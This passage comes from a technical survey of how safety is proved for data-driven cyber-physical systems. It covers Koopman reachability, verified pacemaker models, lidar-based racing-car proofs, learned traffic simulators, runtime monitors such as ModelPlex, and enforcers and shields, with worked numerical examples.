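In *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty*, Ding and Deka (2025) calculate when a system could reach a given region. They look for functions of the state, called Koopman eigenfunctions, that grow or shrink at a fixed exponential rate along every trajectory. The quantity q = v² + 12x in the proof for the braking car is a special case, with a growth rate of zero.

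In a continuous version of the lane example, the distance from the centre shrinks as e^(−t), so the distance is an eigenfunction. A car that starts between 0.4 and 0.5 metres from the centre can be in the zone between 0.1 and 0.2 metres only at times from ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 to ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 seconds. For the unsafe zone between 0.9 and 1 metre, the same calculation gives only negative times, so the car never gets there. When there are several eigenfunctions, each gives a range of times, and the car cannot reach the unsafe zone if these ranges have no time in common.

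Ding and Deka learn the eigenfunctions from data and bound the resulting error in the arrival times. In tests on two systems with two variables each, the error stayed within this bound in all 1,000 trials of each setting. In a test with three variables, a competing method produced a reachable set so large that it overlapped the target region, while Ding and Deka's method found no possible arrival time, which agreed with simulations.

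Their theorem assumes known Lipschitz constants for the logarithm and the phase of each learned eigenfunction, but in the experiments they estimated these constants from samples and multiplied them by a safety factor. The theorem also takes the error of the learned eigenfunctions as given and does not account for errors in the growth rates, which they leave to future work. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a tolerance of 0.1, a risk of 1% and two eigenfunctions on regions of volume 1, two variables need about 850 samples and six need about 83 million.

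### How far these systems are from traffic and hearts

The table compares the four methods for which the papers report tests.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step certificates (Wu and colleagues) | Independent samples; fresh random noise in every step | From most safe states, the next step is probably safe, with a stated confidence | 7 variables |
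| LUCID (Casablanca and colleagues) | Independent samples; smooth dynamics; a large enough radius | A minimum probability of safety over T steps | 3 variables, without the radius |
| Matrix zonotopes (Zhang and colleagues) | Linear or polynomial dynamics; a known noise limit | Contains every reachable state, without any probability | 5 variables (linear), 2 (polynomial) |
| Koopman functions (Ding and Deka) | No noise; known Lipschitz constants and eigenfunction errors | Limits on arrival times, with a stated confidence | 3 variables |

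All of these systems are much simpler than city traffic or a human heart. Seven variables are too few to record one voltage for each of eight heart cells. A junction with ten road users, each described by two coordinates, a speed and a direction, has 40 variables. With 40 variables, the smallest polynomial that Wu and colleagues use would have about 1.1 trillion coefficients, and their settings require about 800 transitions per coefficient.

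These methods can also lack information that faster computers would not supply. Wu et al. and LUCID both assume that the next state depends only on the present state and fresh random noise. But a distracted driver is likely to remain distracted in the next step, and recordings of positions and speeds do not show distraction directly. Similarly, a pacemaker's leads sense activity at two places, but the heart's next beat also depends on how far the tissue between them has recovered.

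Suitable samples are also hard to collect. Both methods draw test states uniformly. In traffic, those states would include many moments just before a collision, so the methods are practical only with a simulator.

Matrix zonotopes are the most practical in this respect because they work with data from ordinary driving. But an engineer who uses them for traffic has to treat other drivers' decisions as noise with a known limit, which means assuming a limit on how hard people brake, as in RSS.

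## Proving safety for a model fitted to data

Indirect methods fit a model of the car or the heart to recordings, prove that the controller is safe with this model, and then work out how far the model is from reality. The last step is the weakest because the proof depends on the largest error the model will ever make, which may not appear in the recordings.

In the braking car example, the size of this error determines whether the proof succeeds. Suppose engineers fit a constant braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. In the model, a car that starts at the 2-metre mark at 20 metres per second stops at the 35.3-metre mark. If the real braking rate stays within 0.5 of the fitted one, the car stops by the 38.4-metre mark, before the obstacle at 40 metres. If the difference can reach 1, the car may not stop until the 42-metre mark, and the proof fails.

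### Hearts that switch between rhythms

The random heart model allows every sequence of beats, so it cannot show how often a pacemaker helps. Measuring this requires a heart model with realistic rhythms and probabilities. *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers* (Chen, Diciolla and colleagues, 2012) connects the pacemaker model of Jiang and colleagues to equations that generate an artificial electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity normally taken from the skin. The paper's software converts each artificial ECG into the times of atrial and ventricular events.

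The heart's initial rhythm is normal with a probability of 40%, fast with 30% and slow with 30%. After each fixed period, the rhythm is drawn again with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Every one-minute window must contain 60 to 100 ventricular beats.

The program went through every possible sequence of rhythms. Over three periods, the pacemaker raised the probability of meeting the requirement from 32.4% to 63.2%. Over nine periods, it raised the probability from 17.2% to 46.4%. The nine-period calculation took almost 17 hours because there are 19,683 sequences.

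Two short formulas reproduce these figures. For k periods, the probabilities without and with the pacemaker are

0.4 · 0.9^(k−1)  and  0.7 · 0.95^(k−1).

The left one is the probability that the rhythm is normal throughout, and the right one is the probability that it is never fast. So the simulated pacemaker corrected every slow rhythm and no fast one, as a pacemaker should. The percentages otherwise depend only on the switching probabilities, which the researchers chose. They write that one could learn these from patient data.

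In 2014, Chen and colleagues replaced the artificial ECG with a network of 33 heart cells, which can also produce pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. They also let random noise weaken the pacemaker's pulses, so that some fail to trigger a beat. Such a model is too complex to check exhaustively, so the group simulated 11,505 one-minute runs. The mode-switch algorithm corrected the fast rhythm in 9,017 of them, or 78.4%.

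They state with 99% confidence that this figure is within one percentage point of the true probability. The bound they cite uses natural logarithms and requires about 26,500 runs for that, but their number of runs is correct only for logarithms to base 10. The error hardly matters, because an ordinary approximate confidence interval also gives a margin of about one point. The heart model is a much larger source of uncertainty. The group used no data from individual patients, and more runs would only make the estimate for the same 33 cells more precise.

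### Pacemakers that respond to exercise

Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, fitted their heart models to people. A rate-adaptive pacemaker speeds up the heart during exercise for patients whose own heart cannot do so. Doctors have to adjust it to each patient, and the exercise tests this requires are often too hard for people with heart disease. A simulated patient could spare them some of these tests.

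The pacemaker in the study has two sensors. An accelerometer responds quickly to movement but is imprecise. The other sensor measures the QT interval, the time the ventricles take to activate and recover, which shortens under physical or mental stress. This sensor responds more slowly but is more accurate. If both sensors indicate activity, the pacemaker follows the QT sensor. If only the accelerometer does, the pacemaker follows it at first and then gradually returns to the resting rate over a minute.

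The heart model has ten conduction nodes with random delays. Paoletti and colleagues fitted it as follows:

1. They measured the intervals between the waves in a person's ECG. The spread of these measurements gives a probability distribution for several of the delays in the model.
2. Two properties of the atrioventricular node leave no direct trace in an ECG. An optimiser searched for the values at which the model's artificial ECG looked most like the recorded one.
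3. They recorded how the person's QT interval varies with heart rate, so that the simulated QT interval changes when the pacemaker paces faster.

One of the three subjects was a co-author of the paper, who recorded 15 minutes of data. The second set was an hour of data from a public database, recorded from someone without any particular arrhythmia. The third came from a man who had recorded his heart while walking around Wales. The researchers fitted a simulated heart to each person's ECG, then added the disease by assumption. They made the atria fire at random, every 0.3 seconds on average, and made the atrioventricular node block some of the beats.

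The researchers estimated the results from repeated simulations, a technique called statistical model checking. In one test they switched off the cross-check between the sensors and let the accelerometer wrongly report exercise for 30 seconds. The pacemaker speeds up in response, which shortens the QT interval. The QT sensor registers the shorter interval as exertion, so the fast pacing can continue after the fault ends. It was 18% to 59% more likely to continue when the model generated the QT intervals during the run than when the researchers played back recorded ones. The fast pacing stopped when the cross-check was on.

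In simulated exercise tests, the pacemaker kept the heart rate close to the target. The main exception came when it used a straight-line formula to convert QT intervals into a heart rate, and one subject's rate fell up to 20 beats a minute short in the harder stages. With a severe block in the atrioventricular node, the pacemaker produced about 90% of all beats.

### What a virtual population shows

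Paoletti and colleagues also built a virtual population from the ECGs of ten people. For each delay in the model, they pooled the measurements from all ten. A simulated beat can therefore combine one person's conduction time with another person's recovery time, and the next beat can use a different combination. One of the paper's charts labels the result "Super-patient", which describes it more accurately than "virtual population".

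Pooling makes the test harder in some respects because it adds variety. The simulated heart rhythm was less regular than that of the three individuals when the pacemaker often picked up false signals. The pacemaker also had to produce over 90% of the beats even without a block.

But pooling can also hide a danger to individual patients. Suppose a pacemaker fails whenever a heart conducts slowly and recovers quickly, and one person in ten has both traits while everyone else has neither. The device fails on every beat for the people with both traits. But if the model draws the two traits independently for each beat, they coincide in only 1% of beats. So a probability computed for the virtual population is not the share of patients for whom the device is safe.

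A better model would keep the ten people separate. But even if the device worked for all ten and they were a random sample of patients, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails for at most 26% of patients. Simulating each person a million times would not lower that limit.

### Pacemakers that learn from a simulated heart

In the Oxford studies, people designed the pacemaker and only the heart model was partly learned. *Show, Don't Tell* also trains the pacemaker, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and is rewarded for good ones. A neural network sets the reward by classifying the latest action as correct or incorrect. The researchers trained this network on 11,000 simulated recordings, about half of which contained an error. They generated the recordings with their own heart model and an existing pacemaker automaton instead of using real ones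 labelled by a doctor.

The researchers tested the finished pacemaker on six heart conditions, for 50,000 time steps each. It delivered 10,735 paces, all of them correct, and missed none. This is a weak test of safety because it covers less than three hours of heartbeats, and the hearts came from the same model used for training. The researchers also assumed that the pacemaker receives clean signals, without noise from muscles or breathing.

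The extracted controllers are more convincing evidence. The researchers converted each trained program into a finite-state machine. The machines were all identical, and a pacemaker designer checked them by hand. An engineer could also verify such a machine against the random heart model, as Jiang and colleagues did with their own design. The guarantee would then not depend on the heart used for training. *Show, Don't Tell* offers no safety guarantee, but suggests using formal verification or a shield that blocks unsafe actions to provide one.

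### A racing car in a corridor

A study of a small racing car went through the whole indirect route and then tested the result in a real corridor. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used a car at one-tenth scale. A neural network steers it around right-hand corners, using only lidar measurements. The researchers fitted these equations to the car:

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  v′ = −1.633v + 0.327(u − 4),  θ′ = (v/0.45) tan δ.

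Here x and y give the position, v the speed, θ the direction, u the throttle and δ the steering angle. They kept the throttle at 16, so the speed approaches 2.4 metres per second.

The lidar model did not have to be learned from data, because the corridor has straight walls. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves at an angle α from the shortest line to the wall, the ray's length is d/cos α. This formula is difficult for a verifier when a ray runs almost parallel to the wall. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, turning a ray from 80 to 81 degrees lengthens it from 4.3 to 4.8 metres, so a small uncertainty about the car's direction causes a large uncertainty in the measurement. Near a corner, the verifier may also be unable to determine which wall a ray hits, and it then has to follow every possibility.

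The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor and drives for seven seconds, through one corner. It must never come within 0.3 metres of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting range into pieces of half a centimetre or less and checked each piece with Verisig, a tool that converts a neural network into an equivalent hybrid automaton. The average time per piece ranged from 1 to 6.5 hours, depending on the network.

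Verisig verified 10 of the 12 networks that used 21 lidar rays. It nearly verified one network with 41 rays, leaving two of 100 pieces unsolved, and failed with 61 rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays. In most cases, the network accounted for about 10% of the computing time, and the equations for the car and the lidar took the rest.

### When the verified car hit the wall

Ivanov and colleagues then let every 21-ray network drive the real car ten times in the corridor as it was and ten times with most of the corridor's shiny surfaces covered. These surfaces can deflect a lidar ray so that it never returns, and the lidar then registers open space where there is a wall.

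The ten verified networks completed 90 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and 64 of 100 in the unmodified corridor, where one of them crashed in all ten of its runs. They would have completed every run if the model had been accurate. The two networks that Verisig could not verify completed 19 of 20 runs with the surfaces covered and 8 of 20 without.

The researchers conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the real corridor resembles the model. But when the surfaces were covered, the networks without a proof did at least as well, so these runs alone don't show that the proof made a difference. The effort needed for the proof was a better guide to how well a network drove. Seven of the verified networks passed with half-centimetre pieces, and they completed 74% of their runs in the unmodified corridor. The other three needed smaller pieces because their steering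 reacted more strongly to small changes in the input, and they completed 40%.

The equations of motion were not the main problem. When the car stood still, over 90% of the rays that returned were within 5 centimetres of the predicted length. In simulation, Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner to check whether missing rays caused the crashes. The table shows the results for four of the verified networks.

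| Network | Real car, surfaces covered | Real car, unmodified corridor | Simulation with five rays missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 safe | 0 of 10 safe | 24% safe |
| B | 7 of 10 safe | 4 of 10 safe | 51% safe |
| C | 8 of 10 safe | 9 of 10 safe | 75% safe |
| D | 9 of 10 safe | 9 of 10 safe | 83% safe |

The simulation puts the four networks in roughly the right order, so the missing rays explain much of the difference. But the researchers found this fault only because the car crashed, and they could not train a network that coped with it.

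### Learning the faults of a sensor

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used the recordings from those runs to add the missing rays to the model. They kept the geometric formula for the lidar and placed a learned noise model after it. For each ray, a neural network determines from the car's position and the ideal scan whether the ray returns. The measurement is the geometric distance if the ray returns and 5 metres, the maximum range, if it does not.

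They used a yes-or-no decision because an ordinary network's output is continuous. A network that predicted distances directly would have to pass through every value between the true distance and 5 metres, so the verifier would have to consider measurements that never occur. A network that alters the image directly is good enough for smooth disturbances such as blur. In a simple benchmark in which a car climbs a hill using camera images, Waite and colleagues verified that the car reaches the top under a range of blur and contrast levels.

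For the racing car, they had only 115 recorded runs, so they trained the noise model on all of them and kept none for testing. To check the model, they used it to simulate four steering networks and compared how often each stayed safe in simulation with how often it had stayed safe in reality.

| Steering network | Safe in reality | Safe with the noise model used for the proof | Safe with the largest noise model |
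|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 97% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% | 27% |

The noise model used for the proof reproduced every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans, and the largest noise model did so in all of them. But the largest model did not predict the share of safe runs any better, so it may have memorised the recordings. Both models ranked the dangerous network as the worst of the four but overestimated its safety.

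Waite and colleagues then added another network that removes the noise from each scan before it reaches the steering network. They proved that the car takes the corner safely from a 20-centimetre starting range. The proof consists of 8,236 pieces that each took about three hours of processor time, or almost three years in total.

The proof covers a more realistic lidar than the one in the first study, but the remaining error has no limit. On average, the steering command computed from a modelled scan was close to the one computed from the real scan, but at some moments the two differed by 30 degrees, the full steering range. The learned noise depends only on the car's position and heading, so the proof does not cover a passer-by whose reflective jacket could make other rays disappear. The researchers left testing the verified system on the real car to future work.

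### A certified limit on the error

If engineers have the true equations, they can limit the error of a fitted model with certainty. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace a complicated equation x′ = f(x) with a simple neural network N and prove that

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every state x in the region of interest.

They then verify the system x′ = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d may take any value up to ε at any moment. Because d can always equal f(x) − N(x), every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this one, so if this system is safe, the original is too.

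For example, suppose air resistance slows a vehicle according to v′ = −0.1v², at speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. The straight line 1.25 − v approximates this curve with an error of at most 1.25. Two straight pieces that meet at 5 metres per second reduce the error to about 0.31, and four pieces reduce it to about 0.08. The networks that Abate and colleagues use consist of such straight pieces. A system that is linear in each piece is a hybrid automaton for which fast tools exist.

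The computer finds the network by alternately training it and checking it with a solver, as Solanki and colleagues do for learned reachable sets, until the solver proves that the error stays within ε everywhere. This does not require a Lipschitz constant, and in tests the method verified two systems that have none in part of the region. Flow*, an established tool, could not handle those two systems, but it was faster on two easier ones, in one case taking 1.3 seconds instead of 215.

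The solver needs a formula for f, so engineers can use a neural abstraction to simplify a detailed heart model, but not to measure how far that model is from a patient's heart. Neural abstractions are also limited to small systems at present. Abate and colleagues tested six systems, with networks of at most 28 hidden neurons, and the solver's computation grows quickly with the number of variables.

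### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Every year, developers of verification tools run them on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth competition for systems controlled by a neural network, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The tools over-approximate what the network may do and combine the result with reachable sets for the rest of the system. They can handle networks with hundreds of neurons but, according to Sasaki and colleagues, not yet the very large networks in many real applications.

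Each benchmark includes its equations. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, ODEs with six variables describe the motion of two cars, and a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, at 30 to 32 metres per second, and the front car then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The tools have to show that the rear car keeps a safe distance for five seconds.

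A proof for this benchmark covers one driver who brakes gently, at a quarter of the rate assumed in the RSS example. To apply it to traffic, engineers would also need to show that real drivers brake no harder and that real cars follow the equations. The benchmark's controller can also differ between tools. In the specification, the network sets a new acceleration ten times a second, but one tool, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously, so it analyses a continuous version instead.

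### Testing a model against known facts

When no equations exist, engineers can at least check whether a fitted model agrees with what scientists already know, which is a form of conformance testing. In 2020, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton checked neural networks that predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so a higher dose should never lead to a higher prediction. They used a verification method that covers whole ranges of inputs and found that networks trained in the usual way broke this rule, even though their predictions were accurate.

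A network can easily learn the wrong relationship from recorded data. People with diabetes often inject insulin before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose, so large doses appear alongside rising glucose. Suppose a network predicts a glucose level of 8.0 millimoles per litre after two units of insulin and 8.4 after three. A controller that relied on these predictions would reduce the dose to lower glucose. Kushner and her co-authors found a way to train networks to obey the rule that more insulin lowers glucose, with little loss of accuracy.

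Similar tests are possible for models of hearts and cars. In a fitted heart model, a pulse immediately after a beat should have no effect. In a fitted model of a car, braking harder on a dry road should not make the car take longer to stop. A model that fails such a test is wrong even if its average error is small, but a model that passes can still be wrong by any amount in ways that no known fact rules out. For example, the racing car's original lidar model obeyed the laws of geometry perfectly but was still wrong.

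### Learned traffic simulators

Driving companies now fit models to far more data than any of these studies used. Waymo's generative world model is one example, and the British company Wayve presented a comparable video model, GAIA-2, in 2025. Other simulators generate only the movements of road users, not images.

Developers measure the realism of such simulators statistically. For generated images, they commonly compute how far the images' overall statistics are from those of real images. For movement, Waymo has run a public competition, the Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which a simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how likely the recorded outcome is, given these versions, as measured by speeds, accelerations, distances between road users, collisions and departures from the road.

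Averaging scores over recorded scenes rewards a simulator for reproducing common behaviour, which is useful for testing but not enough for a proof. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains an emergency stop that the simulator can never produce. If each scene scores between 0 and 1, this failure lowers the average by at most 0.0001, even though the emergency stop is the only one of the 10,000 scenes that matters for the following distance in RSS.

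*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, ranks such models on a scale. It proposes to give AI systems safety guarantees that rest on an explicit model of the world, and it grades these models by how much confidence they justify:

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learning system generates models of causes and effects, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already trust.
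- Level 3: human experts have fully checked the causal models.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5: the guarantee holds in every possible world, so it needs no particular model.

Learned traffic simulators are at level 1, however realistic their images are. The racing car's equations and lidar geometry are closer to level 3 because people can read and check them, but the proof also depends on a learned noise model, which is a black box. The random heart comes close to level 5 for the pacemaker's two rate limits because it allows every possible sequence of events at the leads.

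## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A proof that assumes the driver in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared stops applying if she brakes at 10. Nobody can rule that out in advance, but the car behind can detect it by measuring her speed. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a proof's assumptions still hold. It only has to test the latest measurements, which is far easier than describing all possible traffic. The machine also needs a safe response for when the check fails.

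### From a proof to a check on two measurements

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from models that engineers have already proved safe with KeYmaera X or its predecessor. Besides [α]φ, which covers every run of the program α, the logic of these provers has the formula ⟨α⟩φ, which means that φ holds after at least one run. ModelPlex uses both:

1. Engineers prove that every run of the model is safe if it begins in a permitted state.
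2. They write x for one measured state and x⁺ for the next, and ask whether at least one run of the model leads from x to x⁺.
3. The prover works through the model's choices and ODEs until only arithmetic conditions on x and x⁺ remain. It does this before anyone uses the system.
4. During operation, the monitor inserts each new pair of measurements into these conditions.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system started in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive states so far has passed the check, the present state is safe. The model only has to be right about this drive up to now, not about traffic in general, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety at the next moment.

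Monitoring the safety requirement itself, such as the distance between two cars, detects a violation only after the cars have collided. Monitoring the proof's invariant has a similar flaw, because the controller is proved safe only while the invariant holds.

The checks take little computation. For an adaptive cruise control system, the condition on the controller's commands contains 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations, and KeYmaera X produced it in 3.3 seconds. An older tool's condition on the whole model contains 1,111. Engineers still have to turn such formulas into software without introducing errors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automated this step with formal proofs and tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The monitors then check the remaining question of whether the physical environment fits the model.

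### A lead car that brakes too hard

Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second with a gap of 55.1 metres, the RSS distance for a lead car that brakes at no more than 8. The rear car measures the lead car's position x and speed v every tenth of a second. If the lead car's acceleration is constant between measurements, its part of the check is

t ≤ 0.1,  v⁺ ≥ v − 8t,  x⁺ = x + ½(v + v⁺)t,

where t is the time since the previous measurement. If the lead car slows from 30 to 29.3 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 7 and the speed condition holds. If it slows to 29, it is braking at 10 and the check fails.

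The rear car can still stop in time, because the RSS gap allows for half a second in which it might accelerate. If the rear car holds its speed for τ seconds after the lead car begins to brake, and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 30τ + 90 metres to stop. The lead car stops after 45 metres, so the rear car has 100.1 metres available, including the initial gap, and must start braking within 0.34 seconds. A monitor that ran only twice a second could raise the alarm too late.

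If the brakes need the full half second to respond, this slack doesn't exist, and the gap has to be larger from the start. For this, ModelPlex has a separate prediction monitor, which checks before each command takes effect whether the system would still be safe at the next check if the environment departed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 for a tenth of a second, its stopping distance shortens by only 0.7 metres, but if it keeps braking at 10, the distance shortens by 11.25 metres.

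The prediction monitor needs a limit on how wrong the model can be, and that limit is another assumption about the environment. If the lead car hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, the rear car still hits the lead car at about 70 km/h, even if it starts braking a tenth of a second later. Mitsch and Platzer state that no controller can guarantee safety if the deviation from the model has no limit. In their evaluation, they built a prediction monitor only for a water tank, not for their car models.

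Measurement errors make it harder to detect a violation quickly. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 metres per second, two readings a tenth of a second apart can misstate the braking rate by 2 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 7 may then appear to brake at 9 and cause a false alarm. Mitsch and Platzer avoid such alarms by including the error in the model, so the monitor accepts any readings that a permitted behaviour could have produced. But the monitor may then also accept readings from a driver who brakes at 12. Taking the readings half a second apart would reduce the error to 0.4, but the car has only 0.34 seconds.

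### Switching, editing or stopping

The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to respond to a failed check. It pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simpler, highly reliable one. The advanced controller normally runs the system, but the simpler one takes over when a monitor detects that the advanced controller has missed a deadline or violated its specification.

Mitsch and Platzer note that designs of this kind usually assume the physical system behaves exactly as modelled, and so monitor only the controller. They illustrate the problem with a simulated water tank whose controller acts every two seconds. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands caught an unsafe command after 4 seconds, but it could not detect an unexpected inflow that began at 12 seconds. The check on the whole model detected the inflow at 14 seconds. The tank didn't overflow, because the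 disturbance was small enough for the fallback to correct.

A fallback has to be safe in the conditions that triggered it. If a car's monitor detects that the road is more slippery than the model allows, braking, the obvious response, may not be safe, because the proof of its safety assumes more grip than the road has. The Munich group's cars check each escape manoeuvre against their latest predictions before relying on it, so nobody has to verify the manoeuvres in advance. The check still uses assumptions about grip and other road users.

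An enforcer intervenes less drastically than Simplex. It leaves the original controller in charge and edits only those commands that would break a rule.

The third option is to stop. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016) used the model checker UPPAAL to verify a simulated delivery robot, assuming that obstacles move no faster than 0.2. The robot brakes when an obstacle comes within the sum of the robot's braking distance, the distance an obstacle moving at 0.2 can cover while the robot brakes, and a buffer. A monitor compares the assumed speed limit with the robot's observations. If an obstacle moves at 0.25, the monitor triggers a safe state. Such an obstacle covers a quarter more distance during braking than the robot allowed for, so without an early alarm only the buffer can prevent a collision.

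Their requirement, called passive safety, is that the robot never collides while it is moving. An obstacle may still run into the stationary robot.

### Enforcing a pacemaker's timing

A pacemaker must not stop. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) presents enforcers for programs that run in an endless series of steps, reading inputs and producing outputs in each one. Unlike earlier enforcers, which could halt a program or hold back its events, these must act within the same step and must not change anything that already complies. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), by the same group, extends the method to timing rules, using timed automata whose clocks advance in discrete steps.

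To enforce the two rate limits from the pacemaker proof, an enforcer would need only a clock that measures the time since the last ventricular event:

- If the program orders a ventricular pace before 400 milliseconds have passed, the enforcer removes it.
- If the clock reaches 1,000 milliseconds without a ventricular event, the enforcer adds a pace.

The enforcer would have corrected the late pacing caused by the mode-switch algorithm. It would have added a pace at 1,000 milliseconds, when the pacemaker waited until 1,140. If the program had still ordered its own pace at 1,140, the enforcer would have removed it, because only 140 milliseconds would have passed since the last one. Engineers could add new features without proving again that the pacemaker obeys these two limits, as long as the enforcer is correct.

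An enforcer can exist only if every state in which no violation has occurred has at least one permitted edit. That condition always holds here because a pace is permitted from 400 milliseconds and not required until 1,000. If a doctor could set the upper rate interval to 600 milliseconds and the lower rate interval to 500, one rule would require a pace at 500 milliseconds and the other would forbid it.

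Other conflicts are less obvious. Suppose a third rule requires a ventricular event within 150 milliseconds of every atrial event. If the atrium beats 100 milliseconds after a ventricular event, a pace is due within 250 milliseconds of that ventricular event but forbidden until 400. No change to the outputs can satisfy both rules. Pinisetty and colleagues also let the enforcer edit inputs, so it could hide this atrial beat from the program. The edited record would then comply with every rule. Because the guarantee applies to that record, it can hold even when the patient's actual heartbeats break a rule about the heart's own behaviour.

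Like the original proof, the enforcer doesn't protect the patient against crosstalk, which would reset its clock.

*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) proposes building such an enforcer as custom hardware for each patient, to protect them from attackers who tamper with their device. A monitor that only gives a warning may leave the attack time to succeed, whereas the enforcer maintains a safe minimum level of treatment at all times. The researchers verified the hardware with a model checker. In their pacemaker case study, it added very little to execution time or to power consumption, which matters for an implant that runs on a battery.

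### Enforcers for cars

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, extend the idea to rules that involve continuous motion. In their example, a faulty cruise control must stay more than 10 metres behind another car. It issues commands once a second, and the enforcer uses a hybrid automaton to predict what will happen between commands. The car starts 95 metres behind the lead car, at 10 metres per second. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. With it, the enforcer intervenes four times:

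| Time (s) | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap exceeds 100 m |
| 5.22 | None | Adds "hold speed" as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 9.0 | Accelerate | Suppresses the command because the gap is only 79 m |
| 10.67 | None | Adds "decelerate" as the gap reaches 70 m |

After 15 seconds, the gap was still 55.6 metres. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, which is negligible for commands issued once a second.

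However, the hybrid automaton assumes that the lead car holds a constant speed of 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). Sarwar and colleagues derive the permitted speed from this assumption and a maximum braking rate of 6 metres per second squared for the rear car. At a gap of 50 metres, their formula allows the rear car to travel at 25.9 metres per second. Suppose it is travelling at that speed when the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, just after a reading. If the rear car starts braking at its maximum rate one second later, it needs 82 metres to stop but has only 62. The enforcer corrects bad commands from the controller, but it would need something like the ModelPlex check to detect that the lead car has broken the assumption.

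*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) enforces traffic law in Apollo, an open-source driving system. The software checks each planned path against a formal version of the Chinese road rules and scores how far the plan is from breaking a rule. A positive score means that the plan satisfies the rule, and a low positive score means that the car is close to breaking it. For example, a car that is within 2 metres of the stop line at a red light, and not turning right, must slow to below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds. In one sample plan, the car crosses the line at 3.89 metres per second as the light turns red. That exceeds the limit by 3.39 metres per second, so the plan scores −3.39.

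REDriver intervenes before the score becomes negative, because a pedestrian may move differently from the prediction. It then changes whichever part of the plan improves the score most, such as the speed, and tries to keep the change small. Sun and colleagues tested it on two versions of Apollo in scenarios known to cause violations. They report significantly fewer violations and negligible added computing time. REDriver assumes that the sensor data are accurate, and it cannot correct Apollo's predictions of other road users, which its scores depend on.

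### When several models are plausible

*Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, describes a learning method for when engineers have several candidate models but don't know which one applies. Each model has its own safety proof and monitors. The program discards any model that its observations contradict, and it takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might be on a dry, wet or icy road, where it can brake at 8, 5 or 2 metres per second squared and would need 25, 40 or 100 metres to stop. As long as ice is possible, it has to start braking 100 metres before an obstacle. If it brakes for half a second as a test and loses 2.5 metres per second, the road must be wet, and it can then wait until 40 metres before the obstacle. Fulton and Platzer call this active experimentation, and note that it doesn't always lead to the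 best set of models.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models describes the environment accurately. Suppose the wet road turns to ice 40 metres before the obstacle, after the car has discarded the icy model. By the time its braking shows that the last remaining model is wrong, the car needs 100 metres to stop and has less than 40. Fulton and Platzer widen the range of models by letting engineers prepare ways to change a model together with its proof, but someone still has to foresee the kind of change.

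If no verified model fits, the last resort is an unverified one. A related method uses a single model. While that model fits the observations, the learning program may take only actions proved safe, but when it doesn't fit, the program may take any action. A refined version rewards the program for returning to states where the model's predictions match what it observes. In experiments this worked quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

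Shields for learning programs also depend on a model. In their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain that a shield is computed from a safety rule and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. The computation treats the environment as an opponent and allows every action after which the program can still stay safe forever. If part of the environment is unknown, nobody can determine exactly which actions are unsafe, and the shield may have to rely on a model fitted to data.

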